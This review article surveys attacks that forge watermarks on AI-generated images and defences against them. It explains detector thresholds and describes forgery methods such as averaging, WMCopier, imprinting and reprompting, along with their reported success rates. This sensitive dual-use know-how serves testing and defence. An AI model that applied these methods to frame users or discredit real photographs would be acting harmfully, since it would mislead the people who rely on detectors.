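# Forged watermarks on AI-generated images

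## What a watermark detection claims and how a forged one misleads

A digital watermark is a hidden signal in an image that a program with the right key can find. Companies that run image generators add watermarks so that this program, called the detector, can later recognise their images. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google's system has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Some watermarks also carry a number that identifies the account behind an image, a use called attribution. Forgery means making the detector find a watermark on an image that the watermark's owner never produced.

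*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates forgery with a photograph of the moon landing. A user called Alice asks an image service for a picture of a diving cat, and the service watermarks the result. An attacker obtains the cat picture and transfers its watermark to the photograph, without access to the service's model. The service's detector then reports the moon landing photograph as AI-generated and attributes it to Alice. The detector correctly finds the watermark, and the error is to infer from it that the service's model made the image and that Alice asked for it.

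### From a score to a verdict

A detector gives each image a score, and its operator chooses the minimum score that counts as a detection. Operators usually set this threshold based on the false-positive rate, the share of unwatermarked images that reach it by chance. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a rate of one in a thousand. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) run most of their tests in *Gaussian Shading* at one in a million.

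Gaussian Shading hides a message of 256 bits, each a zero or a one. To test an image, the detector reads 256 bits out of it and counts how many agree with the message on file. An ordinary photograph contains no message, but the detector gets 256 bits from it anyway, and each has an even chance of agreeing. The count therefore behaves like the number of heads in 256 coin tosses: about 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The chance of m or more matches is

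p = [C(256, m) + C(256, m+1) + … + C(256, 256)] / 2^256

where C(256, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits agree. For p to stay below one in a million, m has to be at least 167, or 65.2% of the bits. At 166 matches the chance is already slightly too high.

Attribution needs a stricter threshold than detection alone. Suppose the service has given each of 100,000 users a different message. The detector compares the image with every message and picks the best match, so an ordinary photograph has 100,000 chances to match somebody. If the false-positive rate for one message is p, the overall rate for N messages is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when p is very small.

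| Messages searched | Matching bits required | Share of the 256 bits | Chance that an ordinary image passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 65.2% | 0.62 in a million |
| 100,000 | 167 | 65.2% | about 6 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 182 | 71.1% | 0.56 in a million |

In the middle row, the operator adds users without changing the threshold, and the detector would attribute about one ordinary photograph in seventeen to some user.

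Yang and colleagues checked their formula on 50,000 ordinary photographs, and the measured rates closely followed the predicted curve. That sample is too small to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly, so the curve relies on theory for rates that low. The theory is good for Gaussian Shading because the detector decrypts what it reads, and decrypting data that nobody encrypted gives bits that look random. Other schemes need a separate justification for relying on theory at such low rates.

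The chosen false-positive rate matters more as detectors check more images. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run detectors on most of what people share on the web. In a million ordinary photographs, a detector would produce about 1,000 false detections at a rate of one in a thousand, compared with about one at a rate of one in a million.

This arithmetic applies only to images that have nothing to do with the key. A forged image carries a signal that the owner's system made with the key and that somebody then moved to that image. Kinakh, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking*, tested how much a strict false-positive rate helps against this kind of forgery, which they call a copy attack. They copied a watermark from a single marked image onto unmarked ones, knowing the open-source neural network that the scheme relied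 on but not the secret key. They set the detector to false-positive rates of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million, and every copy passed at every setting. They note that older, handcrafted watermarks were also vulnerable to copy attacks. A very low false-positive rate is thus good evidence that a detection is not an accident, but it doesn't show whether somebody forged the watermark.

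### Watermarks in the pixels and watermarks in the noise

How a forger might move a watermark depends on how the watermark was added. A post-hoc watermark is added to a finished image. In Google's SynthID-Image, a program called an encoder changes the picture in ways meant to be invisible, and a matching decoder checks for the change. Google chose this design because it works with any image generator. But the encoder also works on images that aren't AI-generated, so anyone able to run it freely could mark a photograph.

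Papers classify watermarks inconsistently. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, describe SynthID as a watermark embedded during generation, whereas Gowal and colleagues, who built the image version, say it is added afterwards. Some designs fall in between, such as Stable Signature, which retrains the last stage of an image generator so that every image the generator produces is marked. Müller and colleagues group it with the post-hoc methods because the mark still ends up as a faint pattern in the pixels.

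Semantic watermarks work differently. A semantic watermark is a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, starts. The model removes a little of the noise at each step, guided by the user's text prompt, until a picture remains. Most current models do this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and convert the result to pixels at the end. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the Stable Diffusion models that Yang and colleagues used start from 16,384 random numbers. With the same prompt, different starting noise produces a different arrangement of objects and different small details. The watermark therefore helps determine what the picture looks like, rather than being added as a separate layer on top.

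To find the pattern, the detector has to recover the starting noise from the image, a process called inversion. It runs the model's steps in reverse, using the model's noise prediction at each step to estimate the slightly noisier version that came before. The result is approximate, partly because each reverse step assumes that neighbouring steps change the image by similar amounts. It is usually close enough to find the pattern, even when the detector doesn't know the original prompt.

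*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach. The method takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which expresses it as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It overwrites the random values around the centre, where the low frequencies are, with concentric rings that each hold one constant value. It then converts everything back and lets the model generate as usual. The rings make the watermark robust to rotation, because rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves the rings unchanged.

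To detect a watermark, Tree-Ring inverts the image to recover the noise, takes the noise's Fourier transform and measures how far the values in the central region are from the secret ring values. It turns that distance into a p-value, the probability that an unwatermarked image would come at least as close by chance. A p-value below the threshold counts as a detection. The result is only yes or no, so the basic version of Tree-Ring could flag the moon photograph but not name Alice.

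Wen and colleagues say that controlling the false-positive rate this way makes "false accusations statistically unlikely". That holds for unmarked images that match by chance, but not necessarily for forgeries, because they consider only an adversary who wants to remove the watermark. Even for chance matches, the p-value is only a rough guide to the false-positive rate. Müller and colleagues generated 5,000 unmarked images with each of four models and needed p-value thresholds from 0.016 to 0.026 to get an actual false-positive rate of 1%. That rate, which both teams used for their main Tree-Ring results, would also be far too high for accusing anyone.

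Gaussian Shading, the scheme with the 256-bit message, can name a user. It embeds the message in four steps:

1. It repeats the 256 bits 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers in the starting noise.
2. It encrypts the long string with a secret key, so that the bits look random.
3. It uses each encrypted bit to choose the sign of one number, negative for a zero and positive for a one, and draws the size of the number at random.
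4. It passes the noise to the model, which generates the picture normally.

Since the encrypted bits look random, the noise has the same bell-shaped distribution as any other starting noise. Yang and colleagues prove that, as long as the encryption holds, nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked images from unmarked ones. Müller and colleagues add that the service must give the encryption fresh random input for every image, which the original publication left unclear and some later tests got wrong.

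The detector inverts the image, reads off the signs, decrypts them and takes the majority value among the 64 copies of each bit. Yang and colleagues recovered 99.99% of the bits from untouched images, and about 97% on average after damage such as heavy compression, blur or cropping. The threshold for 100,000 users is 71%, so a genuinely watermarked image can take a lot of damage and still pass. This threshold also helps a forger, who needs to get only 182 of the 256 bits right.

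Both schemes can be forged because inversion does not require the watermark key. The key is needed to read the message, but an attacker can reuse the noise that carries the message without decrypting it. Yang and colleagues anticipated an attacker who inverts an innocent user's picture and then generates something harmful from the recovered noise with a different prompt. When they tested this attack using the service's exact model, the detector traced the result to the innocent user. They advised keeping the model secret, but this is not enough, because Müller and colleagues found that a different, freely available model can also perform the inversion.

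### Other ways to get a wrong answer

In removal, the reverse of forgery, someone alters an image that did come from the service so that the detector misses the watermark. Cao and colleagues treat resistance to removal as robustness and resistance to forgery as security, and a scheme can be robust without being secure. Terms vary between papers, and the Tree-Ring paper uses "Forger" for someone who removes a watermark. Readers who see a watermark described as "robust" should check whether it was tested against removal or forgery.

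A chance false positive looks just like a forgery from the outside, since in both cases the detector flags an image that the service never made. The operator can estimate the rate of chance errors and lower it by raising the detection threshold, though the detector will then miss more of the service's own images that have been damaged. Forgeries have no such rate, because their number depends on how many people want to make them and how hard the scheme is to forge.

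The tool that reports the result can also show the user a wrong message when the detector's score is correct. A service might keep the threshold for checking one message after it starts searching 100,000 messages, as in the middle row of the table, or test for an outdated version of its watermark. Gowal and colleagues note that a deployed system also needs a rule for when to abstain, and a website that reports "uncertain" as "AI-generated" adds another error. Fixing the tool corrects these errors but does not prevent forgery.

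Some tools called AI detectors are classifiers that guess from an image's general appearance whether AI made it, without looking for a watermark. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, call this "post-hoc detection" (unrelated to post-hoc watermarks). They say its reported error rates typically stay above one in a thousand. If a photograph is flagged this way, the classifier has probably misjudged it. It is worth finding out which kind of tool produced the result before suspecting forgery.

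### Who a forged detection harms

A forged watermark on a real news photograph first harms the photographer, who appears to have passed off a generated image as a record of events. It also gives anyone the photograph embarrasses a technical-sounding reason to dismiss it.

If a forger adds a company's watermark to a harmful picture, the company is blamed for an image its model never made. Zhao and colleagues say one benefit of watermarking is that it can help settle whether harmful content came from a given model. A forged watermark leads to the wrong conclusion, based on evidence that seems to come from the company's own detector.

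When the watermark also identifies an account, a particular person has to answer for the image. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the wrongful accusation of ordinary users among the main dangers. Alice would be in an awkward position because she did use the service to request a watermarked picture, though a different one. A complete archive of the service's output could clear her, since it would contain a cat and no moon landing. But Zhao and colleagues point out that such archives take a lot of storage and could expose people's private interactions with the model.

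Forgery also makes correct detections less useful as evidence. Once people know that watermarks can be forged, a user who generated an abusive image can say that someone else planted the watermark, and the detector's report alone isn't enough to disprove that claim.

A forged AI watermark labels an image as artificial, which makes a generated image harder to pass off as a real photograph. Cao and colleagues warn that forgery can make misinformation more credible, which is true when viewers take a watermark as the mark of a trusted source. When the watermark means "AI made this", the forger gains by discrediting a real photograph or by shifting the blame for a harmful one. Someone who wants a generated image to look real has to remove its watermark or forge evidence that a camera took the picture.

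## Testing watermarks added to finished images

To forge a post-hoc watermark, an attacker first needs a sample of the watermark signal. In published attacks, the attacker gets this sample by using the watermarking service or by studying watermarked images, either many or just one. More people can carry out an attack that requires less access, so the access required matters as much as the success rate.

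### Forging with the service's help

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, tested a simple attack in which the forger gets the service to watermark an image of random noise, then blends that image into an unwatermarked photograph. Noise has no objects or outlines to show through, so the blend looks like the photograph with some added grain. The blend also keeps enough of the watermark for the detector to find.

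They tried this on several schemes, using 100 photographs from the ImageNet research collection and 64-bit keys. They cropped and rotated images at random during the evaluation. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random watermarked image above a random unwatermarked one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

The forgeries lowered the AUROC of every scheme tested. RivaGAN, which uses neural networks to hide a message in an image or video frame, resisted forgery best, but some RivaGAN forgeries passed even at low false-positive rates. Forged images were therefore hard to tell from genuine ones across a range of thresholds. An operator would also want to know how many forgeries pass at the threshold the service uses, which AUROC doesn't measure.

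Müller and colleagues object that the attack is unrealistic. A pure noise image is difficult to get from an image generator by prompting, and a service can easily refuse such requests. In the code for the Tree-Ring test, the service creates the noise pixels artificially and then watermarks them, which a real customer couldn't make it do. And if the watermark identifies accounts, the forged image can be traced to the forger, who requested the noise.

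The point about accounts is strong when the forger wants to frame another user, but it helps less when the detector gives only a yes-or-no result, because it would still label a real photograph as AI-generated. Refusing to watermark noise images also helps only if users can't upload a photograph instead.

### What the noise theorem proves

The same paper contains a theorem that is easy to mistake for a proof that forgery always works. It concerns a procedure called diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to clean it up. A faint watermark tends to disappear along with the noise. Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the errors that any detector will make afterwards:

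e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ))) )

- e₀ is the share of watermarked images that the detector misses after purification.
- e₁ is the share of unwatermarked images that it flags after purification. Saberi and colleagues call this the spoofing error.
- ᾱ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives the noise. The procedure multiplies the image by √ᾱ and adds noise with variance 1 − ᾱ.
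- W is the Wasserstein distance between watermarked and unwatermarked images: the smallest average change that would turn one collection into the other.
- erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.

The proof treats an image with random noise added as a cloud of possible noisy images. If the watermark changed the image only slightly, the clouds for the marked and unmarked versions overlap heavily, and no detector can tell which version a point in the overlap came from. The erf term is an upper limit on how well any detector could separate the two versions. The limit holds for every denoising method because denoising can't restore information that the noise destroyed.

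When ᾱ = 0.68, the right-hand side becomes 1 − erf(0.515 × W). This is roughly the value of ᾱ a fifth of the way through the noise schedule that Saberi and colleagues used to plot the bound. The two error rates must then add up to at least 0.47 for W = 1, 0.145 for W = 2, and about 0.0003 for W = 5.

Real watermarks are near the weak end of that range. Saberi and colleagues measured the average distance between marked and unmarked versions of the same image, and RivaGAN had the smallest, at 4.19. Putting 4.19 into the formula gives a minimum error of about 0.002. The measured distance is an upper limit on W, so the true minimum could be higher, but the theorem guarantees little at this noise level. The experiments are stronger evidence, because purification a fifth of the way through the schedule cut RivaGAN's AUROC to 0.62.

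Theorem 1 is mainly a result about removal. Even a large bound would not show that forgery is possible, because the bound applies to the sum of two error rates, for missing watermarked images and for flagging clean ones. A total of 0.47 could mean that the detector misses 47% of watermarked images and never flags a clean one. Saberi and colleagues found that purification mostly lowers the scores of watermarked images and does not reliably raise those of clean ones. They explain that watermarked images are a small target, which a procedure with no knowledge of the scheme or key is unlikely to hit.

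Their Theorem 2 covers classifiers that detect AI images without relying on a watermark. If a classifier's output stays the same with probability at least 1 − α when someone adds noise of a given size to its internal description of an image, the theorem sets an upper limit on its AUROC. The limit falls as the noise grows or as AI images become more like real ones. With α = 0.01, it approaches 0.515, barely better than guessing, as the two kinds of image become indistinguishable. In tests on face-swapped video frames, classifiers trained to withstand more noise did have lower AUROC.

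### Learning a watermark from many images

A forger without access to a watermarking tool can still collect a service's images. Saberi and colleagues trained a substitute classifier on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unwatermarked images, then made small changes to pictures until the substitute's classification changed. These edits often changed the real detector's classification too. For Tree-Ring, changing each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 cut the detector's AUROC to 0.14.

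Zhao and colleagues credit this attack with making unwatermarked images appear watermarked, but the evidence for that is thin. Saberi and colleagues present it as a removal attack in the main text of their paper. In an appendix, they explain that it raised the scores of clean images and lowered those of watermarked ones. The paper gives one AUROC for the combined result and no separate forgery rate. With larger changes, Tree-Ring's AUROC fell to 0.002, so nearly every clean image outscored nearly every watermarked one. Lower scores for the watermarked images could have produced this even if no forgery succeeded.

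In later work, Cao and colleagues left the attack out of their list of forgery attacks, and Müller and colleagues tested it only for removing watermarks. In that test, the attack failed against Tree-Ring when the unwatermarked training images were real photographs, although Saberi and colleagues had found that using real photographs made no difference.

Averaging is a simpler way to learn a watermark. In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024), Pei Yang, Hai Ci and colleagues assume the watermark adds the same faint pattern to every image. Averaging many watermarked images blurs their content together, while the pattern keeps its full strength. Subtracting an average of unwatermarked images leaves an estimate of the pattern, which the forger can add to any photograph.

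The forger needs many images because averaging removes their content slowly. Suppose a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 levels from one picture to the next. The average of 5,000 pictures has a standard deviation of 60/√5,000, or about 0.85 levels, so a pattern one or two levels strong begins to stand out. If the forger has the same pictures with and without the watermark, subtracting one version from the other cancels the content, and far fewer pictures are enough. Without such pairs, the forger can use unwatermarked images from the internet, but any consistent difference between those and the service's images ends up in the estimate of the watermark.

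Averaging works only to the extent that the pattern is the same in every image. Souček and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, found that averaging forged CIN and MBRS well, two neural watermarks whose patterns hardly depend on the image, but failed on Video Seal, whose pattern changes a lot from image to image.

*WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a diffusion model, trained from scratch on 5,000 watermarked images so that it learns to produce images with the watermark. To forge a watermark, the attacker partly inverts a clean photograph into noise and uses the model to restore it. The model's small errors at each step push the picture towards the images it was trained on, which adds the watermark. Stopping the inversion early preserves the photograph's content, and a final adjustment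 reduces visible flaws. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermarking method the service uses or have access to its encoder or detector.

Dong and colleagues compared this with averaging on four schemes, using AI-generated pictures and three sets of real photographs as cover images. They set the detector to a very loose false-positive rate of 5%. The last column of the table gives the match needed for a rate of one in a million, under the same coin-toss assumption as for Gaussian Shading.

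| Scheme | Averaging: forgeries detected | WMCopier: forgeries detected | WMCopier: average share of bits matched | Match needed at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT (32 bits) | 6–11% | 86–95% | 85–89% | 94% |
| HiDDeN (30 bits) | 22–35% | 99.8–100% | 98–99% | 93% |
| RivaGAN (32 bits) | 1–3% | 97–100% | 90–99% | 94% |
| Stable Signature (48 bits) | 2–6% | 99.8–100% | 96–98% | 85% |

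Averaging did little better than chance on three of the schemes. WMCopier succeeded 97% of the time on average, and judging by the last two columns, a strict threshold would not have stopped it on HiDDeN or Stable Signature. A strict threshold would probably have stopped some forgeries on RivaGAN, especially on the AI-generated cover images, where the match was lowest. It would have stopped many on DWT-DCT, an older method that hides bits in an image's frequencies, but it would have been useless to the service because DWT-DCT's own encoder produced a match of only 82–85%.

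Dong and colleagues measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original. At 30 decibels, the typical pixel error is about 3% of the full brightness range, and they treat anything above that level as generally indistinguishable to the eye. The mean PSNR was 32.9 decibels for WMCopier and 30.6 for the averaging method.

They also attacked the deployed watermark that Amazon adds to images from its Titan generator. Amazon offers a public detector, so they could test forgeries against Amazon's own threshold. They generated 5,000 Titan images from just ten prompts and forged the watermark onto 400 other pictures. The detector found the watermark in 99–100% of the forgeries in each set of pictures, usually at its highest confidence level, with PSNR around 32 to 33. When they forged the watermark by averaging, the detector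 found it in only 28–42% of pictures, and the damage was easier to see, with PSNR near 24.

Dong and colleagues reported the attack to Amazon, which released an update on March 28, 2025, to make watermark detection more robust in Titan and its newer Nova Canvas generator. The paper reports attack success rates only for the system before that update.

They also tested a defence that gives each image a message picked at random from a pool, so that a collection of images has no single watermark for a forger to learn. With 100 messages in the pool, 73–78% of forgeries still passed at the 5% setting. Training on 20,000 images, which they estimate would cost about $800 to generate, raised that to 93–96%. They regard the defence as weak because it mainly raises the forger's costs. However, these forgeries matched only about 72% of the message bits, well below the match required at the one-in-a-million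 setting for any scheme in the table. A message pool may therefore work much better with a strict threshold than at the 5% setting.

WMCopier did no better than chance against Tree-Ring, a semantic watermark.

### Forging from a single image

A forger may need only one watermarked image rather than thousands. Kinakh and colleagues' copy attack already worked from one image, but it required knowing the neural network behind the watermarking scheme. Souček and colleagues remove that requirement. They train a model to identify which of two images looks less corrupted, using artificial corruptions in place of real watermarks. They then adjust a watermarked image until the model rates it as less corrupted. Subtracting the adjusted image from the watermarked one gives an estimate of the watermark, which they add to another image.

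The attack needs one watermarked image, no detector and no retraining for each new watermarking scheme. Souček and colleagues report that it reconstructs watermarks faithfully, and contrast it with Warfare, an earlier attack that needs separate training for each scheme. To illustrate the reconstructions, they average the forged watermarks from 100 images, which removes traces of individual pictures. The averages show that the attack finds the right pattern overall, but they look cleaner than the individual estimates.

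A single-image attack also weakens the message-pool defence, because the forger only has to copy the message in the source image, however large the pool is. A watermark that depends heavily on the picture should be harder to transfer this way, because a pattern made for one picture may not be valid on another.

### What a tester should measure

A forgery test should report the share of forged images that pass at the threshold the operator uses. A single AUROC covering both forgery and removal can hide a complete failure at one of them, as the substitute classifier shows. If the watermark identifies users, the tester should also count how often the detector attributes a forgery to the intended victim, using the stricter threshold that a search over all users requires. The test should also include genuine watermarked images, since any scheme can block forgeries by rejecting nearly everything.

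Testers should run attacks at each level of access and vary the number of images the forger has. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) does part of this by testing removal attacks, forgery by averaging over 100 pairs of marked and unmarked images, and forgery from a single image. Zhao and colleagues add that it matters how often an attacker can query the detector and whether it returns a score or only a yes or no. None of the attacks in this section needs to query the detector, but if it is public, a forger can try several versions and publish only one that passes.

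Image quality needs a human check as well as a numerical score. Müller and colleagues found that some attacks left noticeable patterns in images with high PSNR, which averages errors over the whole picture. The cover images should include real photographs with faces and text, where viewers notice small distortions.

The tester should also compress, blur and resize the forgeries, as platforms often do. Dong and colleagues found that forged watermarks usually survived such changes slightly less well than genuine ones. They tried to use this gap to expose forgeries by adding noise and checking which watermarks broke. The method became unreliable when the genuine images were already slightly damaged, which is common for pictures shared online.

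A test with few attempts cannot show that a watermark strongly resists forgery. If none of 100 independent forgeries passes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Someone forging a watermark onto a news photograph may need only one success, so a claim of strong resistance requires testing thousands of forgeries.

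## Testing watermarks placed in the starting noise

Semantic watermarks can be forged, although WMCopier failed against Tree-Ring. WMCopier learns what watermarked pixels look like, whereas a semantic watermark is placed in the starting noise. Müller and colleagues targeted that noise and forged both Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, using one watermarked image and a freely available model.

### Why one image and an unrelated model are enough

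Inversion doesn't require the watermark key, so a forger can recover the noise of a source image and reuse all of it. One source image is enough because its noise contains the complete watermark.

A proxy model can recover the noise that a different model started from, but the reason is less obvious. Müller and colleagues tested every pairing of service model and proxy among seven open models. Forgeries transferred almost perfectly among the closely related Stable Diffusion models. They also transferred well to and from two models that had the same architecture but were trained from scratch on other images.

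Part of the explanation is the autoencoder, which converts pixels into the latent and back. Forgeries generally transferred better between models whose autoencoders produce similar latents. But they also transferred easily between the two models trained from scratch, whose autoencoders are quite different. A service therefore can't tell from its model's design alone how well forgeries will transfer.

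Retraining a public model gives limited protection. Müller and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 anime pictures and used the original as the proxy. Longer training made forgery harder, but the effect levelled off after about 4,000 steps, and forgeries still passed most detection thresholds.

### Imprinting and reprompting

Imprinting copies the watermark from a source image onto an existing cover image, such as a real photograph. The forger inverts both images with the proxy and measures the distance between the two sets of noise, then repeatedly makes small changes to the cover image's latent to reduce that distance. The result still looks like the photograph, but it inverts to noise close to that of the source image, so the service's detector finds the watermark.

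In reprompting, the forger uses a proxy model to generate a new picture from the recovered noise and a different prompt. Yang and colleagues anticipated this attack, but with the service's own model. *CSGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, points out that the forger needs neither that model nor knowledge of the watermarking method. A forger could use reprompting to blame a user for a harmful picture, or imprinting to discredit a real photograph.

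The table shows the share of forgeries that passed when Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy and ran imprinting for 150 steps. The Gaussian Shading detector searched 100,000 users at a false-positive rate of one in a million. It attributed every forgery it accepted to the intended victim. The Tree-Ring detector used a much looser rate of 1%.

| Service's model | Gaussian Shading: imprinting | Gaussian Shading: reprompting, basic / enhanced | Tree-Ring: imprinting | Tree-Ring: reprompting, basic / enhanced |
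|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 98% / 100% | 100% | 90% / 100% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% / 100% | 99% | 97% / 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93% / 100% | 84% | 88% / 99% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 66% / 88% | 23% | 13% / 35% |

Enhanced reprompting makes nine attempts per source image for Gaussian Shading and three for Tree-Ring, and counts as a success if any attempt passes. A forger without access to the detector wouldn't know which attempt had worked, but could publish them all.

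FLUX.1 was the hardest target because its architecture and autoencoder differ from the proxy's. Its latent also has 16 channels, or layers, while the other models have four. Tree-Ring puts its rings in one channel, so its signal is weaker in FLUX.1. The 23% result for FLUX.1 is still far above the 1% expected by chance.

The repetition that makes Gaussian Shading robust also makes it easier to forge. With 64 copies of each bit and independent errors, if a forgery gets just under 54% of the signs right, the detector will read about 71% of the message bits correctly, which is enough to accuse one user among 100,000. For FLUX.1, Müller and colleagues used 256 copies of each bit, which lowers the requirement to about 52% of the signs.

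Lee and colleagues tested imprinting on six schemes, again with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. When the service used that same model, every forgery passed after 100 steps. On FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, 79–94% of forgeries passed for Gaussian Shading and TAG, which both store bits in the noise values. At most 4% passed for three newer schemes, which hide patterns in the noise's frequencies as Tree-Ring does. But on SDXL, 55–100% passed for those same three schemes, so a scheme that resists forgery on one model may not resist it on another.

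All these tests used open models released by 2024, so the success rates may not hold for newer commercial generators.

### Damage to the cover image

Imprinting visibly changes some pictures. After 150 steps, the average PSNR was about 20 decibels, or a typical pixel error of 10% of the brightness range. *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured 37 to 51 decibels for five genuine invisible watermarks, or errors of roughly 1.4% to 0.3%.

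PSNR overstates the visible change here. Imprinting shifts edges slightly, which causes large pixel errors even when the scene looks much the same. Müller and colleagues found that the pictures often kept their overall content and quality, although small faces and text changed noticeably. A forger can protect those areas by excluding them from the changes and pasting the original pixels back.

A good proxy also allows cleaner forgeries. After 20 steps, 99% of Gaussian Shading forgeries against SDXL passed, at about 23 decibels, compared with 26% against FLUX.1.

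Müller and colleagues also tried averaging 5,000 watermarked images to forge watermarks. This forged Tree-Ring in 90–100% of cases, including 90% on FLUX.1, where imprinting reached only 23%. A service that uses Tree-Ring therefore can't rely on an unusual model for protection if forgers can collect thousands of its images. Averaging never forged Gaussian Shading, because its encryption differs for each image and leaves no shared pattern to extract.

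### Why a stricter threshold does not help much

An operator could demand a closer match before reporting a detection. Müller and colleagues tested this on the anime model and PixArt-Σ by comparing forgeries with genuine images that they had compressed, cropped, slightly rotated or otherwise altered. The scores overlapped, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject altered genuine images. Some forgeries scored as well as untouched genuine images.

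The argument is weaker for FLUX.1, which that comparison left out. On FLUX.1, imprinted Gaussian Shading forgeries matched 81% of the message bits on average, while untouched genuine images matched practically all of them. A threshold of 87.5% would reject most of these forgeries and still tolerate some damage to genuine images, but a forger who found a closer proxy could get past it.

### Traces that a forgery leaves

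In *Forging Tree-Ring*, Tamim, Toufique and Islam (2026) repeated the reprompting attack against Tree-Ring on SDXL, using free online hardware. The detector accepted five of six forgeries, all six genuine images and none of six unwatermarked ones. Each forgery took less than six minutes. The experiment confirms that the attack works, but with only six attempts and one watermark key, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

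Tamim and colleagues also recorded how closely each image matched the secret rings. On average, the forgeries matched more closely than unwatermarked images but less closely than genuinely watermarked ones, which suggests that copying the noise leaves errors a detector might recognise.

Lee and colleagues analyse these errors using rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately someone can reconstruct a signal from limited information. They give a lower limit for the average squared error D in the forger's copy of the noise:

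D ≥ D_irr + σ² × 2^(−2(R − I))

- R is the amount of information the forger has about the noise.
- σ² is the variance of the noise.
- D_irr and I both grow with the mismatch between the proxy and the service's model.

More information shrinks the last term towards zero, but D_irr remains, so a forger with a mismatched model can't copy the noise exactly. The formula is more useful for explaining this effect than for predicting its size. Lee and colleagues define D_irr as a difference between probability distributions but estimate it in experiments as extra squared error.

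An inexact copy of the starting noise can still pass. Two unrelated sets of starting noise would have an average squared error of 2. For Gaussian Shading on FLUX.1, Lee and colleagues measured an error of 1.55 when the proxy was Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 0.40 for the service's own inversion. Despite the poor copy, 88% of imprinted forgeries passed in the same pairing.

One proposed defense is to check the recovered noise for distortion before accepting the watermark as genuine. One detector, G-Cos, measures the overall angle between the recovered noise and the original watermarked noise. Another, L-SPD, compares statistics in small patches. Both separated forgeries from genuine images almost perfectly in most tests where the forger used a different model from the watermarker. When both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, G-Cos had an AUROC of 0.955–0.983 against reprompting.

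In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested these detectors under harder conditions. They gave the forger the service's own model and set the detectors to accept 99.5% of undamaged genuine images. With prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, G-Cos flagged only 20–24% of reprompted forgeries. It also flagged 96.8–98.0% of blurred genuine images, because blur distorts the recovered noise too. L-SPD rarely flagged blurred images, but it caught at most 21% of reprompted forgeries and no imprinted ones.

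### Why an undetectable watermark can still be forged

Some newer semantic watermarks are "undetectable", meaning that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked images from unmarked ones, even after collecting many. The key holder can still detect the watermark. One example is the PRC watermark, which hides a random-looking error-correcting code in the signs of the noise. Another, Gaussian Shading++, combines such a code with Gaussian Shading.

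This property defeats averaging, but a forger who copies all the noise doesn't need to recognise the watermark in it. When Wang and colleagues used the service's own model as the proxy, 96–97% of reprompted forgeries and 99–100% of imprinted ones passed. With the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the proxy, the figures were 75–87% and 99–100%.

Lee and colleagues found the PRC watermark much harder to forge when the proxy differed from the service's model. This is probably because PRC tolerates fewer errors, not because outsiders can't detect the watermark. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the detector still recognised 99% of genuine Gaussian Shading++ images after blurring, but only 91% of PRC images. A scheme that tolerates fewer errors also rejects more forgeries made with a poor proxy.

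### Binding the watermark to the picture

Imprinting and reprompting move a watermark to a picture with different content. Content binding makes the watermark depend on what the original picture shows, so the detector can identify the change in content.

*SemBind* (2026) uses a neural network to turn an image's content into a code, then uses that code to scramble the signs of the starting noise. The detector recalculates the code from the image it receives. If the content has changed, the code is different, and the detector can't unscramble the signs well enough to find the watermark. The rejected forgery looks like any unwatermarked image, so the service doesn't learn that someone tried to forge its watermark.

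Wang and colleagues designed Tripwire-WM to report the attempt as well. PRC and Gaussian Shading++ store their message in the signs of the noise values and leave the sizes random. Tripwire-WM uses the sizes to store a summary of the image's content:

1. The service chooses signs that carry the watermark and a serial number, then generates a draft image from them.
2. A neural network called the hashing network reduces the draft to a 128-bit summary of its content.
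3. An error-correcting code expands the summary to 16,384 bits, one for each noise value, and the service encrypts them.
4. Each bit determines whether a value keeps its size or swaps it for the opposite one in the distribution. For example, a size at the 10th percentile, 0.13, becomes one at the 90th, 1.64.
5. The service generates the final image from this noise, using the same prompt.

Swapping sizes in this way leaves their distribution unchanged, and Wang and colleagues prove that the watermark stays undetectable to outsiders.

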